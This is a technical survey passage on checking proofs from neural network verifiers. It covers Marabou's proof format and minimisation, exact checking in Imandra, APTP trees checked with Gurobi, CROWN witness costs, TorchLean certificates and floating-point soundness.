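For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision at $x$ to measure the actual rounding error and activation sizes there. With these measurements, the certifier can use smaller error terms that are still sound. Murray's certifier rejected all the counterexamples described above and certified nothing for the altered networks.

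CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because its inputs are larger relative to $\varepsilon$. Rounding errors grow with the magnitude of the input, while the lead that the proof needs even without rounding errors grows with $\varepsilon$. The input is on average about 207 times as large as $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, since EMNIST-ByClass has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. In double precision, no model lost any proofs to the rounding terms, and in half precision the certifier proved nothing.

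Rounding terms inside bound propagation reduced the results much more. Even in a configuration that undercounts single-precision rounding, GPUPoly retained 99.6% of its real-arithmetic result on MNIST but only between 1.3% and 70.0% on the other four image classifiers. Murray's certifier retained between 76.6% and 99.9% on the same five. Murray attributes GPUPoly's losses to the error term it adds for every product in its analysis, because these terms compound through the layers.

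This suggests keeping the two calculations separate. The witness would bound the exact output, and the checker would then subtract a bound such as $E_\varepsilon$. This is sound if the distance $\varepsilon$ covers the whole input box. Murray tests only Lipschitz bounds, so it is unclear how many proofs with CROWN-style witnesses would still hold after the subtraction.

### Fixing the arithmetic

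If the deployed network makes no rounding errors, the real-arithmetic theorem applies to it directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition for this in single precision. Suppose a neuron's bias and all the products in its sum are whole multiples of the same power of two. If their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ times that power, every partial sum is exact regardless of the order of addition, unless the numbers are extremely large or small. The example network meets this condition for inputs that are multiples of $2^{-22}$, since the absolute values add up to at most 2 in the first layer and 4 in the second.

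Trained networks usually fail the condition, because the product of two 24-bit numbers can need 48 bits. The networks in *Spec2Weights* are unusual because a language model wrote their weights, mostly as small integers or short binary fractions. For other weights, *Spec2Weights* uses the error recursion, which can be pessimistic. It guarantees that a network for computing income tax is within \$1.90 of the correct amount, while the largest measured error was \$0.18.

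The guarantees also depend on the settings of the deployed system. Reduced-precision matrix units, automatic conversion to 16-bit formats and Winograd convolution all violate the guarantees' assumptions. One of the networks computes shortest paths exactly in single precision for distances up to 4,096, but it is wrong from the first step in half precision and bfloat16.

Networks for integer-only processors have fixed arithmetic by design. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the exact bit-level behaviour of such a network as an integer program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. A linear relaxation can also handle these networks, because rounding to the nearest multiple of $s$ changes a value by at most $s/2$, so two parallel lines bound each rounding step.

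For ordinary networks, one can specify the arithmetic by verifying the C program that runs the network, but this is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 false alarms. PeSCo reported 10 false proofs.

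*TAO* proposes checking individual runs after the fact. Its protocol accepts a result if each operation's error stays within a tolerance based on IEEE 754 error bounds and on errors measured in practice. If a proof allows for errors up to the IEEE 754 bounds, confirming that a run stayed within them would show that the proof covers that run. The tolerances based on measured errors are tighter but don't come with the same guarantee for future runs.

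## Proof checkers for LP-based verifiers and their measured cost

Marabou, which combines linear programming with case splits, was the first verifier of its kind to export proofs of its "unsat" answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added this ability in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, and most later measurements build on their work.

### What Marabou stores

Marabou gives each ReLU an extra variable $d = a - z$, the nonnegative gap between its output and its pre-activation. An active neuron has $d = 0$ and an inactive one has $a = 0$, so a case split changes only variable bounds, and all leaves share the same equations $Av = 0$. The biases can be coefficients of a variable fixed at 1. The encoding in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* has no row for the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, so its linear part is looser than that relaxation. Case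 splits and bounds deduced from the ReLUs have to compensate for this looseness.

The proof is a tree of splits with a vector $w$ at each leaf, which holds one number of either sign for each equation. The checker computes $c = A^{\top}w$. Every solution has $c^{\top}v = 0$, so the leaf contains no solution if

$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0.$$

This is the safe infeasibility test for linear programs, with all of $c$ treated as a residual, so rounding $w$ can't make it unsound.

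Marabou doesn't have to search for $w$. For the lower and upper limit of each variable, it keeps a vector that explains the limit as a combination of the original equations. These vectors start at zero, because the original limits need no explanation. When Marabou uses an equation $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$ to tighten the upper limit of $x_i$, it also updates

$$f_u(x_i) = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j f_u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j f_l(x_j) + r,$$

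where $r$ expresses this equation in terms of the original ones. Once a variable's upper limit falls below its lower limit, $w = f_u - f_l$ proves the contradiction. One vector thus replaces separate proofs for all the tightenings that led to it.

Bounds that follow from a ReLU can't be derived from linear equations, so Marabou records them as lemmas. Each lemma contains a known bound, a vector that proves it, and the new bound derived from the known one. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) lists five rules for a ReLU.

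| Known limit | Learned limit |
|---|---|
| $a \ge l$, with $l > 0$ | $z \ge l$ |
| $z \ge l$, with $l > 0$ | $a \ge l$ |
| $a \le u$ | $z \le u$ |
| $z \le u$, with $u \le 0$ | $a \le 0$ |
| $z \le u$, with $u > 0$ | $a \le u$ |

To prove $a_3 < \tfrac74$ in the example network, Marabou would add the negation $a_3 \ge \tfrac74$ and look for a contradiction. Three lemmas, all from the first rule, lead to one:

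| Known limit | Why it holds | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| $a_3 \ge \tfrac74$ | Negated claim | $z_3 \ge \tfrac74$ |
| $a_1 \ge \tfrac74$ | $a_1 = z_3 + 1 - a_2$ and $a_2 \le 1$ | $z_1 \ge \tfrac74$ |
| $a_2 \ge \tfrac34$ | $a_2 = z_3 + 1 - a_1$ and $a_1 \le 2$ | $z_2 \ge \tfrac34$ |

The vector $w$ then adds the two equations of the first layer. Their sum is $2x_1 - z_1 - z_2 = 0$, but the left side is at most $2 - \tfrac74 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12$. The proof needs no splits. Without lemmas, this encoding forces Marabou to split all three neurons, and the smallest proof tree that does so has four leaves.

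### What an accepted Marabou proof leaves open

A Marabou proof contains its own copy of the problem, with the equations, the initial bounds and the list of ReLUs. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Marabou preprocesses the problem before proof production, and the proof doesn't cover this step. An accepted proof therefore shows that the stored problem has no solution, but not that the stored problem matches the network.

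The initial limits matter most here, because a false one can make the checker accept a proof of a false claim, as in the earlier example with $z_3 \le \tfrac12$. A checker could prevent this by building the equations from the network file and recomputing the initial limits with interval propagation, which takes far less work than checking the tree.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou answered 113 with "unsat". The proofs had 1.46 million leaves, and checking failed on 77 of them, about one in 19,000. These failures were spread over 16 queries, so only 97 of the 113 answers had a complete proof. Isac and colleagues then checked the 77 leaves with a slower solver that they trusted, which confirmed that none contained a counterexample. All 113 answers were therefore correct, but 16 of them depend on that second solver as well as on the checker.

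### Exact checking in Imandra

Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imandra's arithmetic is exact, and users can both run the checker and prove properties of the same code.

On five ACAS Xu proofs, the fastest complete check with Desmartin and colleagues' 2023 prototype took between 311 and 2,210 seconds, 121 to 180 times as long as the C++ checker, which took between 2.6 and 15.1 seconds. Checking lemmas took about four fifths of the prototype's time. The prototype could also accept lemmas without checking them. This mode took 11 to 50 seconds with a different data structure for vectors, but a single false lemma can then invalidate the whole proof.

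By 2025 Desmartin and colleagues had proved the main part of the checker correct. Their later paper proves that if the checker accepts a tree, the stored problem has no solution. The proof shows that a valid vector rules out every solution in a leaf and that the two sides of each split cover their parent, then extends the result to the whole tree by induction.

The printed covering lemma contains a mistake that would make the formal proof fail. It sets the upper bound of the pre-activation to 0 on both sides of the split, which omits every input where the neuron is active. The program, which is what the theorem is about, sets the correct bounds.

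The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU lemmas. Imandra has code for the five rules, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved it sound, so they switched the lemmas off in Marabou for their 2025 experiments. They also leave for future work a proof that connects the stored problem to the original query. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Proofs checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
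|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, but this compares Imandra's checking time with Marabou's search time. Imandra took roughly 900 times as long as the C++ checker on one benchmark and 8,000 times as long on the other. The experiment left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, and Marabou produced no proofs for queries it settled during preprocessing.

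Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of lists for vectors cause most of the slowdown. The lists may well be the larger problem. Checking a leaf multiplies each exported number by the entries of $A$ only once, so the fractions don't grow from layer to layer as they do in a backward pass. A list stores every zero, and reaching an entry requires going through all the earlier ones.

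### Removing lemmas that no proof uses

Marabou records lemmas as soon as it deduces them, so its proofs can contain unnecessary lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes two ways to remove them.

Dependency analysis starts from the vector at a leaf. If a variable's coefficient $c_i$ is positive, the check uses only the variable's upper limit, and if it is negative, only the lower limit. The analysis keeps the lemmas that prove these limits, the lemmas used in those proofs, and so on. Numbering the lemmas rules out circular proofs. In the example, the leaf uses the lower limits of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and their lemmas both use the lower limit of $z_3$. If Marabou had also recorded the lemma $z_3 \le 2$ because $a_3 \le 2$, it could now delete it.

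Dependency minimisation then uses the margin by which a check succeeds. Suppose the sum at a leaf is $-2$ and replacing a learned limit with the original one raises it by 1. The sum is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need that lemma. The method tries the lemmas with the smallest effects first, which removes as many as possible from each vector's list. In the example it removes nothing, because dropping the lemma for $z_1$ would raise the sum from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac94$. (The printed algorithm also drops a lemma when this brings the sum to exactly 0. The checker would then reject the leaf, so the slip can lose a proof but can't validate a false one.)

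The next table compares Marabou's original proofs with those after both steps, averaged over the queries that every method solved. "Vectors" is the total number of leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Vectors | Verification (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66 → 8 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| CORA (digit images) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
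| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

Before minimisation, CORA was the only benchmark where checking took longer than verification. Its network has seven layers of 250 neurons, the largest in the study. Verification and checking together took 2,911 seconds before minimisation and 1,849 after. Dependency analysis alone reduced the total to 1,719 seconds because it added almost nothing to the verification time, although it left more lemmas to check.

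The smaller proofs also saved memory. An ACAS Xu problem has about 600 equations, so storing 302,021 vectors in full would take 1.5 gigabytes, and harder queries need far more. The original version of Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. With dependency analysis it never ran out, and the number of completed "unsat" proofs rose from 82 to 107. On MaxLeaky, however, the lemmas were harder to remove, and the extra bookkeeping slightly reduced the number of solved queries.

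These times come from the C++ checker. Imandra has not yet checked minimised proofs with lemmas, so the fastest measured checks still lack a formal guarantee.

### Proofs through a smaller network

Another way to shorten a proof is to verify a smaller network whose possible behaviors include all of the original's. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a witness that combines a proof of the property for the smaller network with a proof that this network includes the original's behaviors. The method removes neurons with similar ranges and adds their possible contribution to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval.

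In the example, we could remove $a_2$ and use its range $[0, 1]$ instead. Then $z_3 = a_1 - 1 + e$ with $0 \le e \le 1$, and the best bound is $a_3 \le 2$. This proves $a_3 < \tfrac94$, but to prove $a_3 < \tfrac74$ the verifier would have to put $a_2$ back.

A mistake in the paper's example shows why the second part needs a check. The removed neurons contribute between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$ to the output, but the problem given to Marabou uses the interval from $-0.05$ to $0.45$, which the paper gives as the range of the output itself. The wrong interval excludes values that the original network produces, so Marabou could prove false claims. The proposed proof rules would catch the error because they derive the interval from the removed weights and ranges. Elboher and colleagues report no measurements and leave the implementation to future work.

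### Storing only the tree

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* introduces a format, APTP (activation pattern tree proofs), that stores far less than Marabou's proofs. It lists the neurons that each leaf assumes to be active or inactive, with no multipliers, slopes or intermediate bounds. For the claim $a_3 < \tfrac54$, the file would list the three leaves of the earlier branch-and-bound proof in three short lines. Any verifier that splits neurons already has this tree in memory.

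APTPchecker, a Python program, reads the network from a separate file, checks that the tree is complete, computes its own neuron bounds and encodes the ReLUs exactly, using switch variables. It then uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to check whether the encoding has a solution at each leaf, and accepts the proof if Gurobi finds no solution for any leaf. The core of the program has 600 lines, and optimisations add another 200.

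This design makes the checker independent of the verifier's arithmetic and bounds. If the verifier closed a leaf because of a wrong interval, the checker wouldn't use that interval, and Gurobi would search the leaf for counterexamples from scratch. But the tree is more of a hint than a proof, because neurons that a leaf doesn't mention keep their switch variables and Gurobi may split them. A file with one leaf and no splits would pass for any true property if Gurobi had enough time. In the example, Gurobi would find that the maximum of $a_3$ is 1 without the tree.

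The leaves are often hard problems. Trees from NeuralSAT needed 95 checks on average, and their leaves had an average of 601 undecided neurons. Trees from α,β-CROWN needed more checks, 230 on average, but their leaves had only 414 undecided neurons on average. A verifier could therefore make checking easier by splitting further than it needs to, since the checker can work on many small leaves in parallel.

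*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes two further optimisations. The checker looks for neurons that are always active or always inactive and removes their switch variables, which increased the number of solved problems by 36%. After closing a leaf, it also tries the parent node, because it can skip the other child if the parent has no solution. This second optimisation alone increased the number of solved problems by 5%, and the two together increased it by 46%.

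### How to read the comparison with Marabou

The anonymous preprint tests 400 robustness problems on 16 image classifiers, with a combined limit of 1,000 seconds for verification, proof generation and checking. NeuralSAT with APTPchecker completed 363 problems, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. On the convolutional networks, NeuralSAT completed 177 and Marabou completed 1.

However, these totals depend on the verifiers as much as on the checkers, because Marabou's checker can't check a proof that Marabou failed to find in time. The benchmark also excludes ACAS Xu because its networks don't need neuron splits, although Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's proofs on those networks.

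The NeurIPS 2025 version adds a fairer test. Its slides, *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, describe an extension that makes Marabou output APTP trees too, so both checkers can run on the same 54 problems Marabou had solved.

| Checker | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's | 4 | 204 | 785 |
| APTPchecker | 3 | 9 | 38 |

Marabou's checker and APTPchecker are about equally fast on typical problems, but APTPchecker is about 20 times faster on the hardest ones. This is surprising, since Marabou's checker only multiplies and adds, while APTPchecker solves optimisation problems. But Marabou's proofs can contain hundreds of thousands of vectors, whereas Gurobi can often close a large part of the tree in one step. The slide has the mean and median headings the wrong way round, since 54 times with a median of 204 seconds can't have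 a mean of 4 seconds.

The format's main advantage over Marabou's is that it works with other verifiers. Depending on their settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified between 337 and 400 of the problems, and APTPchecker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting proofs. Checking the rest reached the time limit, which is not evidence that the verifiers' answers were wrong.

Both versions of *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describe the checking algorithm in their abstracts as proven correct. The proof is on paper and assumes that the solver is correct. The preprint also reports an automated analysis of the code, but only for a simplified version of about 100 lines, with no optimisations and a made-up test in place of Gurobi. The analysis tool confirmed 58 execution paths before it ran out of time. This gives some confidence in the loop over the leaves, but errors are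 most likely in the encoding and the solver.

### Should a checker trust an LP solver?

The preprint defends the use of Gurobi by noting that proof checkers commonly assume a few external tools are correct. For example, a checker built on a theorem prover relies on that prover. The preprint also suggests running several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

APTPchecker removes α,β-CROWN's 20,000 lines of code from the trusted base, and a bug in that code is unlikely to coincide with an error in Gurobi on the same leaf. APTPchecker is probably the most useful of these tools today for catching bugs in a verifier.

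But the comparison with theorem provers fits Gurobi poorly. A typical theorem prover has a small core that checks each step exactly, while Gurobi is a large closed-source program that computes in floating point and accepts small constraint violations. The checker also relies on findings that a problem has no solution, which are the hardest answers to trust. SCIP got such an answer wrong in the earlier study of integer programs. A second solver would help against isolated bugs but less against badly scaled problems, which can cause errors in any solver that uses floating point.

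Safe dual bounds would let the checker keep Gurobi's speed without trusting its answers. When Gurobi finds that a linear program has no solution, it can return the multipliers that led to this conclusion, and the checker can test them with the safe bound. If the verifier ran Gurobi and exported the multipliers, the checker wouldn't need a solver.

APTP's leaves complicate this, because most of them still have switch variables. Gurobi may close such a leaf by splitting it internally, and then no single set of multipliers proves the result. For example, APTPchecker accepts a tree with one leaf for $a_3 < \tfrac54$, but the triangle relaxation only proves $a_3 \le \tfrac53$. A separate program would have to split the leaf into the three cases from before and find multipliers for each. Many leaves may not need this splitting, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT usually close a leaf with a linear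 relaxation. Multipliers exist for such a leaf whenever the checker's neuron bounds are as tight as the verifier's.

The neuron bounds need the same treatment, because APTPchecker obtains some of them by solving optimisation problems.

The witness would grow but should remain manageable. The largest network in the benchmark has 3,920 neurons, so with one multiplier for each layer equation and at most two for each ReLU, a leaf needs fewer than 12,000 numbers. An average NeuralSAT tree with 95 leaves would take about 9 megabytes, plus the evidence for the neuron bounds. Rounding the multipliers to two bytes each would cut the 9 megabytes to a quarter. Nobody has built such a checker for APTP trees, so its speed and the share of leaves it could close are unknown.

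## The cost of re-checking linear bounds compared with re-running the verifier

A checker for linear bounds has to repeat backward passes that the verifier already ran, so the amount of computation a witness saves depends on how much searching the verifier did beyond those passes.

### Counting multiplications

A digit classifier with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 250 neurons and ten outputs has about 511,000 weights. Robustness requires the right class to have a positive margin over each of the nine wrong classes. A backward pass for one margin multiplies by each weight matrix once, which takes about 0.5 million multiply-adds. Li and colleagues say such a pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

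The intervals for the hidden neurons take far more work. Those of the first layer follow directly from the input box. For a neuron in layer $k$, the weights into that neuron already give the coefficients on layer $k-1$, and the pass continues through the matrices $W^{k-1}, \dots, W^1$. With two bounds for each neuron, the total is

$$2 \cdot 250 \cdot \sum_{k=2}^{6} \bigl(196{,}000 + 62{,}500\,(k-2)\bigr) = 802{,}500{,}000.$$

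This is almost 1,600 times as much as the pass for one margin. In general, a network with $L$ hidden layers of $d$ neurons each requires about $L(L-1)\,d^3$ multiply-adds, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight and doubling the depth roughly quadruples it.

The work is still modest for this classifier, since one processor core can do 0.8 billion multiply-adds in about a second. Recurrent networks are harder because every token adds layers. In a timing run for *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, one CROWN bound for a GRU took 8.4 minutes on a processor, and one for Mamba, another recurrent model, did not finish within 15 minutes. A checker that recomputes such a bound would need at least as long on the same hardware.

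### What the checker can skip

Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of search in α,β-CROWN: gradient ascent on the intermediate and final bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes. A witness records the results of this search, so the checker doesn't have to repeat the optimiser's iterations, bound the cases that the verifier later split, or compare possible splits.

The next table gives the estimated work for the digit classifier, assuming 20 gradient steps per optimisation, as in LeCates and Wu's experiments. The weights are constants, so computing a gradient repeats each matrix product about once, and a step takes about twice the work of a plain pass. In the last row, the verifier optimises the slopes separately in each case but keeps the intermediate bounds from the root, and one margin needs 1,000 leaves.

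| Method | Verifier (billion multiply-adds) | Checker (billion multiply-adds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CROWN | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| α-CROWN, final slopes only | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| α-CROWN, joint optimisation | 33 | 0.8 |
| Branch and bound, 1,000 leaves | 42 | 1.3 |

For plain CROWN, the witness saves no computation because a fixed rule determines every slope. Checking then amounts to re-running the verifier in sound arithmetic, with a much smaller program. The witness saves little more for α-CROWN in its default setting, which optimises only the final pass, because that pass takes little computation. The savings become large when the verifier splits cases or also optimises the intermediate bounds, as Luna does by re-running the full CROWN analysis at every step. In the last row, most of the checker's work still goes into the root's intermediate bounds, and the leaves would take more work than those bounds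 only if there were more than about 1,600 leaves.

These counts don't account for the checker's slower arithmetic. Outward-rounded double precision needs an additional product with absolute values, which doubles the multiply-adds from 0.8 billion to 1.6 billion. If an exact multiply-add takes 50 nanoseconds, the full pass takes 40 seconds. With a general-purpose fraction type that takes a microsecond per multiply-add, the pass takes 13 minutes. A verifier on a graphics processor can finish its search in less than 13 minutes.

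A witness can still make checking take less computation than a plain CROWN run if it specifies which neurons need a backward pass. Interval propagation through the whole network takes only about a million multiply-adds. If its bounds are tight enough for nine neurons in ten, the checker's work falls to roughly 80 million multiply-adds. The verifier has to do extra work to find the neurons that need a backward pass, but it can use fast arithmetic.

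### The size of the witness

The replay design exports slopes, and the other design exports the coefficients at every layer. The estimates below use one byte per slope and two bytes per coefficient, and assume that every hidden neuron is unstable. The classifier itself takes 2 megabytes in single precision.

| Exported data | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CROWN slopes | 0 | None |
| One slope per neuron for all bounds | 1,500 | 1.5 kB |
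| Slopes shared by all neurons of a layer | 21,000 | 21 kB |
| Separate slopes for every bound | 1.9 million | 1.9 MB |
| Coefficients for every bound | 1.9 million | 3.8 MB |

The third row contains 7,500 slopes for the intermediate bounds and 1,500 for each of the nine margins. Even the largest witness is less than twice the size of the network, so storage is unlikely to be a problem for a single relaxation.

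Branch and bound adds data for each leaf. Storing a full set of slopes for each of 1,000 leaves takes 1.5 megabytes. If the leaves share their slopes, each leaf needs only its splits and their $\beta$ multipliers. With ten splits per leaf and four bytes per split, the whole tree takes 40 kilobytes.

### Testing matrix products at random

Exported coefficients allow a much cheaper check that accepts a tiny probability of error. Most of the work consists of matrix products $G = HW$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and each row of $H$ holds the coefficients of one bound. Suppose the verifier exports both $H$ and $G$. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a way to test such a product without computing it. The checker picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

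$$G r = H (W r).$$

This takes three matrix-vector products. The tests for all the classifier's intermediate bounds take about 5.5 million multiplications instead of 802.5 million. The checker must also compute a constant for each exported coefficient, so the overall saving is closer to a factor of 50.

If the exported product is wrong, $G - HW$ has a nonzero entry in some column $j$. Once the other entries of $r$ are fixed, at most one value of $r_j$ makes the check miss this error. If the checker draws $r_j$ from $N$ equally likely values, it misses the error with probability at most $1/N$.

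In the example network, one proof of $z_3 \le \tfrac74$ uses the coefficients $\tfrac58$ and $\tfrac38$ for $z_1$ and $z_2$, which give $1$ and $\tfrac14$ for the inputs. In units of $\tfrac18$, $H$ is $(5, 3)$ and $G$ is $(8, 2)$. Suppose a bug changes $G$ to $(8, 1)$, which would lower the bound to $\tfrac{13}{8}$ without justification. The test then compares $8r_1 + r_2$ with $5(r_1 + r_2) + 3(r_1 - r_2) = 8r_1 + 2r_2$, and these are equal only if $r_2 = 0$.

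The test requires exact equality, so in ordinary floating point even a correct product would usually fail because of rounding. Allowing a tolerance would lose the $1/N$ guarantee. The verifier therefore has to export $G$ as exact integers, at roughly eight bytes each, which increases the witness from about 4 to 30 megabytes. The checker can keep its own numbers short by calculating modulo a prime larger than any possible difference between the two sides. It must choose $r$ after receiving the witness, because someone who knows $r$ in advance can construct a wrong product that passes.

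With $N$ near $2^{61}$, an undetected error is far less likely than a bug in the checker, which is good enough for most users. But an accepted witness then proves the property only up to that small probability of error, so a proof assistant can't accept the result as an ordinary proof.

*Certified but Private*, from August, presents the main CROWN checker to appear since spring 2026. It uses cryptographic proofs, which leave a small probability of error. The checker covers the whole recursion through the hidden layers and adapts the last pass to prove a set of inequalities $Cf(x) \le u$. The network's owner has to prove every step cryptographically, which usually takes far longer than the computation itself, so the method suits secret networks better than routine checks.

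### TorchLean's certificates

*TorchLean* describes the most developed checker for linear bounds in a proof assistant. Its certificate for α,β-CROWN contains the following data for the nodes of the network:

- an interval for the pre-activation, from interval propagation
- a lower and an upper bound, each a linear function of the network's inputs
- a slope $\alpha$ for the lower line of each unstable ReLU
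- an optional label $\beta$, which is $-1$ for an inactive neuron, 1 for an active one and 0 otherwise.

The checker goes through the nodes in order. At each one, it confirms that the dimensions fit and that the certificate has already covered the node's inputs. It then applies Lean's own rule for that node type, using the exported slopes and labels, and compares the result with the exported linear functions. After the last node, it tests whether the output bounds imply the property.

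This is a replay that also stores the linear functions it computes. They make it easy to find the node where a faulty certificate has its first error, but the checker could compute them itself from the slopes. For the digit classifier, storing them would add about 2.4 million numbers.

The label $\beta$ records a neuron's phase and is different from the multiplier of the same name in β-CROWN. In the earlier leaf with $z_1 \le 0$, the checker rejects the label $-1$ because it requires an upper limit of at most 0, and the root interval for $z_1$ is $[-1, 2]$. An exporter could shorten the interval to $[-1, 0]$, but only the split justifies this. The format also has no field for the multiplier that improved this leaf's bound from 1 to $\tfrac23$, so it can't reproduce everything β-CROWN proves with a split.

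How much of this does Lean prove? The table summarises the paper and the project's documentation.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the network's graph | Defined in Lean |
| Interval propagation for supported operations | Proved for real numbers |
| ReLU lines with slopes and labels | Proved, given correct intervals |
| From correct steps to bounds on all nodes | Proved |
| Conversion of ONNX and VNN-LIB files | Trusted Python program |
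| Search by α,β-CROWN | Not trusted |
| Match between Lean's arithmetic and the hardware | Assumed |

TorchLean's manual lists linear layers, sums, products, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and sine among the supported operations. Convolutions and softmax are not on the list. The software can run on networks that contain them, but the manual warns against treating the results as proofs. According to TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)*, the proofs for the α and β rules are in a separate file, which the main proof module does not import.

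Appendix E describes branch-and-bound certificates for which the checker confirms that the leaves cover the input region and that every leaf's bounds are sound. TorchLean's documented leaf format is much weaker because the solver's bounds are not checked. The documentation suggests recomputing them as a later extension.

### What TorchLean's measurements show

For the 30 digit problems mentioned earlier, the paper also reports running times.

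| Program | Method | Proved | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval propagation | 0 | 6.05 |
| Lean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 |
| Lean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 |
| External, processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 |
| External, graphics processor | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 |

Even with imported slopes, Lean took 1.7 times as long as the external program took to run its entire optimisation on a CPU. Appendix E suggests that closing the gap would require certificates that include better intermediate bounds or splits. This fits the operation counts above, where most of the operations go into computing the intermediate bounds.

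A second experiment checks a classifier for small images of digits, with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layers. The network classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 of those 349 for changes of up to 0.02 per input. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and at most 0.057. The checks are fast because two bounds for each of ten outputs take only 1,280 multiplications, and the network has no ReLU to relax. If the time grew in proportion to the number of multiplications, the 0.8 billion multiply-adds for the six-layer classifier would take about 20 seconds.

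The count of 318 may also be too low. The paper's test compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on the other scores. Suppose two scores are $x$ and $x - 0.1$, with $x \in [0, 1]$. The first is always larger, but separate bounds only show that the difference is at least $-0.9$. For a linear classifier, bounding each difference directly would give the exact answer with about the same work.

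### Ordinary floats in a proof assistant

All 30 of the digit problems ran with Lean's built-in double-precision numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, has no definition of these numbers and can't calculate with them. The six results therefore came from running a compiled program, and Lean has not checked a proof of robustness for any of them. *TorchLean* labels these rows "Lean-verified", but in the paper's terms they are "checked" rather than "proved".

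The soundness theorems concern real numbers, but the program rounds to the nearest double. Neither the program nor the paper bounds the resulting error for these runs. The error is probably harmless, because on a network of this kind it would be far less than a millionth unless the coefficients are very large. But a property that appears to hold by a tiny margin could pass only because of rounding, which a checker should prevent.

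Comparing linear functions introduces a further error. Appendix E rounds the exported and recomputed numbers to a common grid and requires them to match. This can reject a correct certificate, since 0.12349 and 0.12351 are almost equal but round to different multiples of 0.001. It can also accept numbers that differ by almost a full grid step. The manual instead describes a tolerance, which allows for digits lost when the verifier writes decimal numbers.

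Neither rule rounds outwards, so if the checker continues with the exported numbers, later layers can magnify an accepted difference. With 250 weights of size 0.1 per neuron, each layer can multiply an error by up to 25, so a difference of $10^{-6}$ could in the worst case grow to about 10 after five layers. If the checker continues with its own recomputed numbers, the tolerance can't affect soundness.

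TorchLean already contains most of what a rigorous version needs. It has an executable model of single-precision arithmetic, written in Lean, and intervals built on this model that provably contain the real results. But the model is slow. In one stage of an experiment with neural controllers, PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean with this model took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long. That stage searched for counterexamples and trained the networks, so the factor for checking bounds may differ. Integer arithmetic with outward rounding would probably suit a checker better, because Lean supports direct reasoning about integers.

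### A formally verified certifier

Another option is to prove the whole certifier correct, which removes the need for witnesses. Tobler and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz-based method, which is simple enough to verify. Their program first computes a network's Lipschitz constants (limits on how fast its outputs can change), then certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. These constants act as a witness that the program can reuse for every input.

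Bugs in an earlier, unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues show why the proof was worth the effort. A mistake in the code that computes the limits made them far too small for networks with small weights. For one altered digit classifier, the certifier certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. Another mistake made it certify any output whose scores were all equal as robust at any distance.

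The verified program is almost as precise as the unverified one. On a digit classifier, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. Its proof takes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors as axioms.

The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases and covers only robustness in Euclidean distance. It gives useful results mainly for networks trained for this kind of certification. On small colour images, it reaches 35.95% correct and provably robust answers, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified methods, which use more advanced networks. It may be the simplest route to a trustworthy guarantee for someone who can choose the network, but it offers little to someone who has to verify an existing network or a different property.

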